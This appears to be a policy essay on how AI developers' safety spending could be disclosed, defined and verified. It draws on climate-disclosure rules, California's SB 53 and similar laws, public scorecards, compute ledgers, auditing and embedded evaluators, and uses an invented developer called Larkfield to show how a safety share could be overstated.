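The European Union has its own standards, the ESRS. Their original version requires a company that takes significant action on the climate to disclose the capital and operating expenditure for that action and relate those amounts to its accounts. This comes closer to testing whether money backs a promise, because the spending is attached to a particular action.

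The European Commission has since revised the standards, cutting mandatory disclosure requirements by more than 60% and letting companies omit commercially sensitive information in some circumstances, according to *Commission adopts revised ESRS text* by the European Outdoor Group, a trade body for outdoor brands. A data-centre owner might try to use that exemption to keep the price of a power contract secret. The accounting firm Grant Thornton says that companies in the first group to report won't have to disclose the future financial effects of climate change until their reports for 2028.

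The European Commission allows companies to use the revised standards for the 2026 financial year. It sent the text to the European Parliament and the Council, which could still reject it, according to *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS and Voluntary Sustainability Reporting* by EFRAG, which drafted the technical advice. EU lawmakers have also narrowed mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic may have European subsidiaries that are too small to be required to report.

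### The Taxonomy ratio

The EU Taxonomy comes closest to a legal definition of green spending. It is a list of economic activities, with conditions that each must meet to count as environmentally sustainable. An activity is "eligible" if it is on the list and "aligned" if it also meets the conditions. Companies that report under the Taxonomy disclose the aligned share of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure. For capital expenditure the calculation is:

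capex ratio = capex on aligned activities ÷ all capex in the year

The total is the year's additions to long-lived assets before depreciation, including many leases. Suppose Larkfield adds $20 billion of assets in a year.

| Investment | Capex | Aligned capex |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that meet the conditions | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Other data centres | $12.4 billion | $0 |
| Solar farm | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
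| On-site gas generators | $0.4 billion | $0 |
| Offices | $0.2 billion | $0 |
| Total | $20.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

Larkfield's ratio is 35%, but only 5 percentage points of that are investment in clean energy, through the solar farm. The other 30 points come from data centres that qualify mainly because they follow energy-saving practices and use less harmful refrigerants. The conditions the EU adopted for data centres in 2021 don't require them to run on clean electricity.

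The ratio also depends on how Larkfield pays for its power. If it bought the solar farm's power under a long-term contract instead of building the farm, the payments would normally be operating costs. Its capex would fall to $19 billion and its ratio to 32%, even though the grid would gain the same solar farm. The ratio also excludes carbon removal credits and renewable energy certificates, because they aren't capital expenditure on an aligned activity. It therefore leaves out much of what AI companies buy to meet their climate targets.

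Emissions can rise with little effect on the ratio. At the price Anthropic reportedly paid for its gas generators, Larkfield's $400 million would buy 200 megawatts. If the generators ran at 80% of capacity and emitted 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 630,000 tonnes a year. Removing them would raise the ratio by less than one percentage point. If Larkfield doubled every line in the table, it would build twice as many gas generators and still report a ratio of 35%.

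Since January 2026, companies have also been able to skip assessing immaterial activities, which are those that contribute less than 10% of turnover, capital expenditure or operating expenditure, according to the European Outdoor Group's guide to the changes. Larkfield's solar farm, gas generators and offices together make up 8% of its capex, so it could leave all three unassessed and report a ratio of 30%. The rule saves work and, in this case, lowers the reported share, but it also removes the detail most useful for understanding Larkfield's energy choices. ESG News' *EU Simplifies Taxonomy Reporting to Cut Compliance Burden for Companies by 2026* reports that the same reform cut the number of datapoints for non-financial companies by 64%.

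Even so, Taxonomy ratios have a big advantage over the safety figures that AI developers publish, because the law defines both the numerator and the denominator. Two companies with the same investments should therefore report about the same ratio. A critic can object to the Taxonomy's conditions for data centres without first finding out which definition each company used.

### Climate disclosure in the United States

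California's SB 253 covers AI developers that the European rules may not cover. It applies to public and private companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion, which should include OpenAI and Anthropic. The state regulator's preliminary list for California's climate laws included more than 4,000 companies, according to ESG Today's *California Sets August 2026 Deadline for First Corporate Climate Reports*. SB 253 requires companies to disclose their emissions but not their spending.

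Companies had to report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions by 10 November 2026 and were due to add Scope 3 in 2027. The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court left the Scope 1 and 2 requirement in place but held that the Scope 3 requirement probably violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges treated a company's report of its own operational emissions as commercial speech, which a state can require if the rule directly advances a substantial interest.

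Scope 3 concerns other companies' conduct, so the judges applied a much stricter test. They found that companies would have to rely on suppliers' data or industry averages, which were too inaccurate to justify the requirement. California could instead encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates, they found. They also held that a companion law on climate risk, SB 261, is probably unconstitutional because it requires companies to make predictions and value judgements about how climate change should affect their business.

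The ruling removes much of what SB 253 could have revealed about AI. Since rented chips normally fall under Scope 3, OpenAI could comply fully by reporting emissions from its offices and any data centres it controls. Google and Amazon would not have to report supply chain emissions under the law, though these make up most of the emissions they currently report.

The first reports may also be incomplete. California's regulator promised leniency in the first year, according to Crowell & Moring's *CA SB 253* (2026), and Davis Polk's *CARB defers initial SB 253 reporting deadline* mentions special treatment for companies that weren't collecting the data in December 2024. The appeals court's ruling isn't final, and a lower court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. The law has a clause allowing courts to strike down one part and keep the others, according to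 National Law Review's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a federal rule that would have gone further on spending. It would have required listed companies to disclose material expenditures directly related to their climate targets or transition plans, according to Sidley's *SEC Finalizes Climate-Related Disclosure Rules Ushering in a New Era* (2024). "Material" means important to a reasonable investor. A company that spent $30 million a year on carbon removal and $40 billion a quarter on data centres could have argued that the $30 million wasn't material, even if its whole climate promise depended on that spending.

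The rule never took effect. The SEC (2026) suspended it in April 2024 because of lawsuits, stopped defending it in March 2025, and proposed on 29 May 2026 to rescind it entirely. The agency argues that it had no authority to adopt the rule and that the cost to companies outweighs the benefit to some investors. Kathy Fallon of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, replied that the rule was imperfect but would have given investors consistent information about financial risks, according to the Associated Press's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026).

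The SEC's argument about its authority could also prevent a federal rule on safety spending. If courts accept the argument, any disclosure requirement without a close link to the securities statutes or to financial information is at risk, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*. Safety spending is a financial figure, so a rule limited to costs might be more likely to survive in court than one about the dangers of AI. But the SEC would have to want such a rule, and it is reducing disclosure in general. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes proposals to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and to give newly listed ones at least five years of lighter requirements. If they are adopted, Anthropic's investors could learn less about its spending in its first years on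 the stock market.

The SEC has also proposed rescinding the rule that gives shareholders a federal right to put proposals in a company's voting papers. Shareholders have used such proposals to demand information that no regulation requires, as they did with Meta's climate targets.

| Rule | Spending that a company must disclose | Who sees it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS S2 | Capital deployed towards climate risks and opportunities | The public | Binding where a country or exchange has adopted it |
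| ESRS (original version) | Capital and operating expenditure for significant climate actions | The public | Shorter version available for 2026 |
| EU Taxonomy | Aligned share of turnover, capex and operating expenditure | The public | In force, with simpler reporting |
| California's SB 253 | None, only emissions | The state and the public | Scopes 1 and 2 in force, Scope 3 on hold |
| SEC climate rule | Material expenditure on climate targets and plans | The public, had it taken effect | Never in force, and the SEC proposes to rescind it |

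### AI safety laws

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to serious incidents, and what internal governance ensures they do so. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from using their models internally, to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

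None of these documents has to include a budget, a headcount or an amount of compute. A developer could describe an excellent testing procedure in its framework and assign two people to it. The public can read the framework, apart from passages the developer removes to protect trade secrets or security, but the reports to the emergency office are confidential.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. They won't have to tell the state or the public what they spend on carrying out the framework.

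The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor or a company's directors could see spending figures under those arrangements, but neither report describes a duty to publish any.

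The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these texts to mention resources directly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires companies that sign it to give the people responsible for managing serious risks the resources they need. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, these include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

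This clause would have been useful to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose requests for chips were reportedly refused. But the code doesn't set a minimum. A company decides how many people and chips are appropriate to the risk and doesn't have to publish the numbers. A manager who received half the chips she asked for would have to show that the rest were necessary, which is difficult when nobody knows how much testing is enough.

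Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risks. The Commission has been able to demand further information since August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could therefore ask a developer for its risk managers' budget, but the public might never see the answer.

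The AI Act already requires developers to document how much computation they used to train a model and how much energy it consumed, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. European regulators can therefore learn the size of a training run, but not necessarily how much computation the developer used to test the model. A developer that labels its computing jobs by purpose could easily add the testing figure to the same document.

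### Liability for false statements

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their published frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose Larkfield claims that it used 10% of its research compute to reduce catastrophic risks, but its records show 6%. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Larkfield might reply that it reached 10% by also counting work that advances safety and capability equally. SB 53 doesn't define safety work, so a court could find that claim reasonable. The penalty is also a small deterrent for the largest developers, since Anthropic earned $1 million about every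 eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

SB 53's protection for employees may matter more than its fine. A developer can't retaliate against staff responsible for managing serious risks if they tell the authorities about a violation, or about activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees know whether the promised chips arrived. The people who told Fortune about OpenAI's broken budget promises in 2024 feared losing their jobs or shares, and some of them might now have a safer way to complain. A small safety budget alone doesn't violate the law, but staff could report it if they reasonably believed it made the developer's work that dangerous.

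Securities law exposes a company to much larger claims. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as those in a chief executive's interview, they normally have to prove intent or recklessness and show that the falsehood caused their loss. A false safety figure would also have to matter to investors. It might if a company had promised careful testing and its shares collapsed after an accident that the skipped tests would probably have prevented.

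American law gives companies more protection for statements about plans than for statements of fact. A listed company is generally protected from liability for a forecast if it labels the statement as forward-looking and meaningfully warns of what could go wrong. This protection excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, but it can cover the company's later plans. The abandoned SEC climate rule would have extended the protection to climate targets and transition plans, "other than historical facts", according to JD Supra's *Narrowing the Scope*. A company could have missed its 2030 target without being liable if it had reported its past emissions and spending accurately.

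Consumer law applies even to companies without listed shares. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising claims, and its guidelines warn companies against broad environmental claims, such as "eco-friendly", that they can't substantiate. But a case needs a specific misleading claim. California defended SB 253 by arguing that companies were misleading people by publicising their climate commitments. The judges found no evidence in the record that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

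The EU has gone further with a directive that member states had to apply from 27 September 2026. A company that advertises its future environmental performance to consumers needs a public, detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. The directive lists resource allocation among the elements the plan may need, and an independent expert must regularly check progress. Google could still tell European consumers that it aims for net zero by 2030, but only with such a plan. No comparable rule covers a developer that advertises its future work on safety.

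### Why vague promises are safer

A company's lawyers would probably prefer the first statement in this table to the last, whatever the company spends.

| Larkfield's statement | What could make it false or misleading |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority." | Very little, since a court may dismiss it as a general boast |
| "We devote substantial resources to safety." | Evidence that it devotes almost none |
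| "We plan to use 10% of our research compute for safety next year." | Evidence that it had no such plan or knew it couldn't carry it out |
| "We used 10% of our research compute for safety last year." | Computing records that show 6% under any reasonable definition |

Specific public statements are easier to disprove, which gives companies a reason to be vague. SB 53 strengthens this incentive because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If Larkfield's framework promises safety researchers 10% of research compute, the company may break the law by giving them 8%, but if it promises "appropriate" compute, the company can give them 2% and argue that this is appropriate. Larkfield can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

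OpenAI's experience shows that putting a number in a pledge can cause a company trouble even when nobody sues. Its 20% pledge led to leaks, a letter from five senators and years of argument over the words "secured to date". A company that had promised only to invest in safety would have had no percentage to explain, even if it had given its researchers fewer chips. Any executive who watched this has good reason to leave numbers out of the next pledge.

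Investors, recruits and politicians may give vague promises less credit, and European consumer law now treats some general environmental claims as unfair. Anthropic published its 6% without any legal duty, which suggests that a developer can sometimes expect to gain from being specific, at least about the past.

When disclosure is voluntary, heavier penalties for false statements could give companies another reason not to publish spending figures. A duty to report solves this problem because leaving out the figures would also break the law.

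### A spending line for safety

A safety version of the Taxonomy ratio could use the same kind of fraction:

safety share = research compute used for listed safety work ÷ all research compute

Research compute is a better total for measuring safety's share than capital expenditure, since many developers rent their chips and safety work rarely involves buying a separate building. Staff would need a separate line, because some safety work uses many people and few chips. The filters that check customers' requests would also need one, because they run on the computing that serves customers, not on research compute. Larkfield, with the same 6% of research compute as in earlier examples, might report the following.

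| Work | Amount | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research with little effect on capability | $160 million | $4 billion of research compute | 4% |
| Research mainly for safety that also improves capability | $80 million | $4 billion of research compute | 2% |
| Research that advances both equally | $160 million | $4 billion of research compute | 4% |
| Filters and monitoring for customers' use | $100 million | $2 billion of compute for customers | 5% |
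| Pay of safety staff | $60 million | $2 billion of total pay | 3% |

The company would have to publish all five lines, so it couldn't choose the most flattering definition.

The law would need to define which work belongs on each line, as the Taxonomy does for economic activities. "Alignment research" is too broad, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. The law could instead describe specific tasks, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and specify where to report them if the results also go into a product. Developers would also need a common rule for shared jobs. If one training run serves both a safety experiment and a new product, they could divide its chip-hours by a method they disclose, or put the whole run on the line for equal benefits.

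Developers should report spending for a full financial year, since a large training run can distort the figures for a week or a quarter. They should count rented and owned chips the same way. A developer that reports in money should use the same price per chip-hour for safety as for other research. Otherwise, it could raise its safety share by charging the safety team more for the same chips. Developers should list grants to outside researchers separately.

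Regulators shouldn't copy the Taxonomy's 10% threshold, because a small share may be what readers most need to know. Under such a rule, Anthropic could treat its 6% as immaterial and report nothing.

Developers would probably object that the totals reveal trade secrets, since rivals could work out how much computing goes into research. But MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong, so not every developer needs to keep them secret. If legislators accepted the objection, they could require developers to publish only the percentages and give the dollar amounts to a regulator.

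An American law of this kind would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge. A report on how a developer used its own chips last year resembles the Scope 1 and 2 reports that the appeals court allowed in November 2026. A duty to predict future safety needs or explain whether the current budget is adequate would be harder to defend, because the court objected to forced predictions and value judgements in SB 261. The definition of safety work could raise the same objection. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring developers to report chip-hours for specific tasks and leaving the word "safety" out of the form.

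## How can the claims be checked?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, reports that safety work took 8.8% of its research compute last year. The true figure is 6%, or $240 million of $4 billion. Busy researchers mistakenly labelled 3% of the other work as safety, which added about $113 million. Outsiders could check the claim in several ways, from reading what Larkfield publishes to sending evaluators into its offices, but only some of these would catch the mistake.

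### Public scorecards

A scorecard turns evidence about a company into points or grades. To score 16 companies on the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues started with each company's blog posts, research papers, policies and model documentation. They then used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search engine, for evidence on each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators, and read the pages it linked to. They stopped gathering evidence at the end of 2024.

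The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with at least 60% each. Companies did worst on the three indicators for protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and together earned about eight of 48 possible points.

None of the 30 indicators measures spending. The two closest indicators measure whether a company advances AI safety research, however little, and whether it empowers its trust and safety teams.

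OpenAI's first place illustrates this limitation. The study covers the months in 2024 when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and Fortune reported that the company's leaders had refused the team's requests for chips. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so these events could hardly have lowered OpenAI's score. They had a fair reason, since the exclusion treats all companies alike and lets each one improve its score by publishing more. They also recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise.

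The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, test results and a 34-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they thought right. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

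| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

None of the 37 indicators has spending, staff numbers or compute in its title. The closest ones, on a company's technical safety research and its support for outside researchers, are in existential safety, the area with the worst grades. Nine of the survey questions concern safety practices, frameworks and teams, so some answers may mention resources. The index also criticises xAI for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But a reviewer would mostly have to guess whether Larkfield's safety research was large for a company of its size.

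Expert reviewers can recognise a token effort, which a yes-or-no indicator can't do. Meta earned at least 60% from Wang and colleagues but only a D+ from the institute's reviewers. The institute repeats its assessment about twice a year and carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can follow a company over time. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C between the two editions, and xAI from D to F.

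Outsiders can neither recalculate the grades with other weights nor see how far the reviewers disagreed. The choice of areas also affects the overall score, which seems to be roughly the average of the six areas. If so, adding a seventh area for resources and giving Anthropic an F in it would lower the company's score from 2.66 to 2.28, which is OpenAI's current score.

Climate scorecards do include spending. Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to cut their emissions, includes capital allocation in its benchmark. Among other things, its assessors look for a public commitment to align capital expenditure with the company's emissions target. The benchmark mainly covers heavy emitters such as oil companies and power utilities, and it relies on what they disclose. Still, an oil company that sets a net-zero target but keeps its drilling budget unchanged can lose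 marks for the budget.

A safety scorecard could do something similar with three yes-or-no questions. Has the company promised a minimum amount or share of a stated total? Has it published what it spent? Has an outsider confirmed the figure? OpenAI could claim the first point for its 2023 pledge, though the total is open to argument. Anthropic could claim the second for one week in July 2026. Neither seems to have earned the third, and Larkfield wouldn't earn it for its 8.8% until an outsider had examined its records.

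### Compute ledgers

A developer's records of its computing jobs are much better evidence than its publications. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Chips can be counted, and only a few companies have enough to build the leading models. Dean and Larsen proposed a detailed method in November 2026, in which a company logs its jobs, classifies them, publishes the totals and has an outside auditor verify them.

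The company starts by recording every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also identifies the owner, the code and the datasets. It links the job to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it. At a company where agents do a lot of the research, one request from a safety researcher might set off hundreds of jobs. Without these links, an auditor would struggle to tell what most of those jobs were for.

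The log can be less detailed for customers' jobs. It records the account, the model and the amount of text, and it keeps the conversation unless the customer's agreement forbids this. It also records whether the company later trained a model on the conversation, because a job that serves a customer can also help build the next model.

The company then converts all chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. This can greatly change the safety share if safety researchers get the older chips. Suppose Larkfield ran only four research jobs in two weeks, and each of its new chips did the work of four H100s.

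| Job | Chips | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run for the next model | New | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Experiments on better training data | New | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Tests for knowledge of biological weapons | H100 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Research on detecting deception | H100 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety share | | 17.9% | 5.2% |

Safety accounts for 17.9% of the chip-hours but 5.2% of the computing. The conversion from chip-hours to computing isn't exact, because a new chip may be four times as fast as an H100 at one task and twice as fast at another. If each new chip counted as two H100s, safety's share of the computing would be 9.8%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

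Next the company sorts the jobs into capability research and other work, using AI for much of the sorting and people for the rest. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were spare, broken or newly delivered. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 7% of compute is idle, 64% goes to capability research, and 4% goes to research with little effect on capabilities.

One proposal is to publish the results every two weeks, which would make it hard for a company to pick a flattering week. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that aren't capability research, so that readers could see what sort of work the company counts. The company would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

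According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to confirm both that the company used the compute in its records as it claims and that the records include all of its compute. Missing compute can distort a safety share even if every label in the ledger is right. If Larkfield left out $1 billion of its capability research, its $240 million of safety work would make up 8% of the remaining $3 billion, rather than 6% of the full $4 billion.

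Lifland wants outside auditors, ideally with government support, and considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. He aims to slow AI development, and a government could enforce a limit using confidential figures. Publication matters more when a company has made a promise to the public, because otherwise the public has to trust whoever saw the figures.

Any such system also needs rules about which activities to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for measuring what it takes to develop a model, meant to be practical, hard to game and unlikely to discourage responsible risk management. Counting rules could discourage it if a law applied to any model that took more than a certain amount of compute and safety tests counted towards that amount, because a developer just below the limit could avoid the law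 by testing less. A ledger that records safety tests separately would let regulators exclude them from the limit and still include them in the safety share.

The ledger has its own weaknesses. Dean and Larsen published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of their plan. They think the basic version would not be reliable if companies were under heavy pressure to evade it. Executives could lie, or employees could conceal work from them. Teams could also improve the numbers without outright lying by changing how they describe their projects. This last risk would probably grow if safety shares became a target. Researchers now gain little by labeling a job as safety work, but they would gain more if the label helped them get chips or helped the company comply with a rule.

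Dean and Larsen expect the legal risk of a false report to make chief executives and boards want their own staff to check the figures first. That seems plausible for a listed company. Legal risk wouldn't do much about honest disagreement over labels, since an executive who sincerely believes a project is safety work has no reason to fear reporting it that way.

Other researchers are working on much stricter checks. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is about verification between rival countries, for example under an agreement to slow AI development, using equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Checking a safety share doesn't require anything that strict, because checkers can usually assume that the developer's cloud suppliers and accountants aren't all helping it to cheat.

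### Small errors and small shares

Larkfield's mistake shows why the safety share is an unusually difficult figure to get right:

reported share = true share + (other work × portion wrongly labelled safety)

= 6% + (94% × 0.03) ≈ 8.8%

The researchers labelled 97% of the non-safety work correctly, but the reported share of safety work is still 47% higher than the true share. There is so little safety work that failing to label 3% of it would lower the reported share by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is not enough to offset the error.

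The smaller the true share, the worse the problem becomes.

| True safety share | Reported share if 3% of other work is mislabelled | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 147% |
| 4% | 6.9% | 72% |
| 6% | 8.8% | 47% |
| 11% | 13.7% | 24% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 12% |

The 4% and 11% rows match the two invented disclosures in Dean and Larsen's proposal, which show a company before and after it moves compute out of capability research. This move would make the company's safety share both larger and easier to measure. To measure a true share of 6% to within half a percentage point, Larkfield could mislabel at most about 0.5% of its other work.

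The same arithmetic shows that an auditor can easily find the mistake by sampling only jobs labelled as safety. About 32% of the compute that Larkfield labelled as safety was something else. If an auditor picks 30 jobs from the safety category, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, about 10 should be mislabelled. If the auditor picks 30 jobs from all research instead, on average fewer than one should be wrongly labelled as safety, and there is about a 42% chance of finding none.

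Dean and Larsen's random sample of 30 projects comes from the small category, so it would probably reveal Larkfield's problem, but it would allow only a rough correction. With 30 projects, the auditor could conclude that the true share was probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. With 300, the range would narrow to about 5.5% to 6.5%. Both ranges depend on the auditor judging each project correctly, and a one-paragraph description may not be enough for that.

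Dean and Larsen believe that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. They don't say in their summary of these measures what the 6% is a share of, which matters a great deal for a category as small as the 4% in their example.

| If the 6% is a share of | Possible error, as a share of all compute | Possible true value of the 4% |
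|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 percentage points | 0% to 10% |
| Capability research | 3.8 percentage points | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| The reported 4% itself | 0.2 percentage points | 3.8% to 4.2% |

The error may be a share of all compute, which is perhaps the most natural reading because the proposal is about dividing up all of a company's compute. If so, the error is larger than the whole category, and larger than the 3% to 4% of all compute that Anthropic's safety research seems to take. (Anthropic's published 6% is a share of its research compute and matches the error figure only by coincidence.) An auditor who allowed that much error couldn't tell whether Anthropic's safety research had doubled or stopped.

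The proposal is accurate enough for its main purpose, which is to verify limits on capability research. If a company reports that such research takes 64% of its compute, it is still clearly the largest use even if the figure is off by six points. Checking a promise about safety with the same ledger requires much greater accuracy in one small category, and the most efficient way to get it is to examine nearly every large job in that category.

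### What an auditor could verify

Companies already pay for independent opinions on their accounts and emissions, a service accountants call assurance. This assurance is either limited or reasonable, depending on how much the auditor tests.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Interviews with staff, and comparisons with earlier years and related figures | The same, with tests of the company's controls and of individual records |
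| Form of the opinion | The auditor found nothing to suggest that the figure is materially wrong | In the auditor's opinion, the figure is right in all material respects |
| Common use | Emissions reports | Annual accounts |

Limited assurance might catch Larkfield's mistake if it was new. If the company had reported 6% the year before, an auditor would ask why the share had jumped to 8.8%, and somebody might look at the labels. But the figures would look consistent if researchers had been making the same mistake for years, and the auditor would have little reason to look further. Reasonable assurance should catch the mistake either way, provided that the auditor samples enough jobs from the safety category.

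An auditor could still accept the mistake because it isn't "material". Auditors tolerate errors too small to affect a reader's decisions, and for company accounts they often start from about 5% of a key figure such as profit. If the auditor used 5% of Larkfield's research compute, the limit would be $200 million. The mislabelled $113 million would fall below that, although it makes up almost a third of the reported safety compute. If the auditor used 5% of the reported safety compute instead, the limit would be about $18 million and Larkfield would have to correct the figure. Anyone who commissions an audit of a safety share should therefore require the auditor to base materiality on the reported safety compute.

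Auditors also compare a company's records with outside documents. This is called reconciliation, and much of it would work for compute. Suppose Larkfield rents all its chips at $2.50 an hour. Its compute bill of $6 billion implies 2.4 billion chip-hours. If the ledger contains only 2.2 billion, an auditor would ask about the other 200 million. They might have been idle, or Larkfield might have paid more for some chips than the auditor assumed. But if they all went to capability research, leaving them out would raise the reported safety share of research compute from 6% to 6.9%.

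For chips that a company owns, the electricity bill can replace the cloud invoice as a check on the ledger. A data centre might have 100,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle, including cooling. If the ledger shows 70,000 busy chips on average, the site should use about 110 megawatts. An average of 135 megawatts on the bill would suggest that another 25,000 chips were busy. The check is rough because power use varies with the type of job and the weather, but it would reveal a large amount of work missing from the ledger.

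An auditor can use payroll to confirm how many safety staff a company has. At Larkfield, an auditor could take 25 names from the list of safety staff, confirm that the company employs them, and ask each person and their manager what they worked on. Engineers who spend a fifth of their time on safety are harder to check. Unless they record their hours, the auditor will have to accept an estimate, but can check whether managers across the company estimate in the same way.

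None of these comparisons would catch the mislabelled 3%. Larkfield paid for those chip-hours and recorded them in its ledger, and the totals agree with the invoices. Bills and payroll show that the company used a resource, but rarely what it was for. An auditor has to read the code or talk to the researchers to find that out.

Accountants can't do this part on their own, since few of them could judge whether an experiment makes a model safer. Auditors already hire geologists to help assess an oil company's reserves and actuaries to help assess an insurer's liabilities. They could hire AI researchers to help assess safety spending, although many of the best-qualified people work for the company being audited or one of its rivals.

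The lack of an agreed definition of safety work is a more serious problem. Auditors check a figure against stated criteria, and for emissions most companies use the same international accounting rules. Safety work has no equivalent, so an honest auditor could approve figures of both 4% and 10% for the same use of chips. Readers would still learn from the audit that a company had followed its own definition, but they couldn't use it to compare companies.

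A company normally chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Auditors of listed companies' accounts face regulators, lawsuits and long-established professional standards, which partly counteract this. An auditor of safety spending would face fewer of these constraints, at least at first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. An audit of spending would be narrower and could probably begin sooner, because much of the work resembles ordinary accounting.

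### Evaluators inside the company

People with access to a company's staff and systems can investigate things that an audit of records might miss. They can ask a safety researcher whether a project is really about safety, or whether managers refused her last three requests for chips. They can compare her answers with internal messages and plans.

METR's review of Anthropic is the most prominent recent example of an outside check on an AI developer. The Associated Press story carried by WPXI reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine its internal data and interview its staff, but doesn't mention who paid for the review.

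METR studied the speed of development rather than the allocation of resources, so its review is useful here mainly for showing whether an outside organisation can work inside a leading developer and publish an independent conclusion. METR did both, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The same restriction would do less damage to a review of a safety share. Evaluators need to describe what research achieved to support a conclusion about how fast it is moving, and a rival could learn from that description. They can confirm a safety share in one sentence, such as "the company's published figure is accurate to within one percentage point, under its own definition", which reveals neither the company's methods nor how many chips it has. If evaluators found Larkfield's mistake, they could report that its safety share was overstated by nearly half without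 naming the projects.

Embedded evaluators stay at a company longer than METR's reviewers would on a single visit. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies to assess their safety practices independently. He also wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run mandatory tests.

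OpenAI has since taken at least a first step toward embedding evaluators. In his 19 November newsletter, *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz referred to the company's "somewhat embedded evaluators", and about two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he described the announcement as allowing "at least some form" of them. His wording suggests he thinks their access falls short of full embedding. An evaluator who can test a model but can't see the compute budget would be little help in checking a promise about resources.

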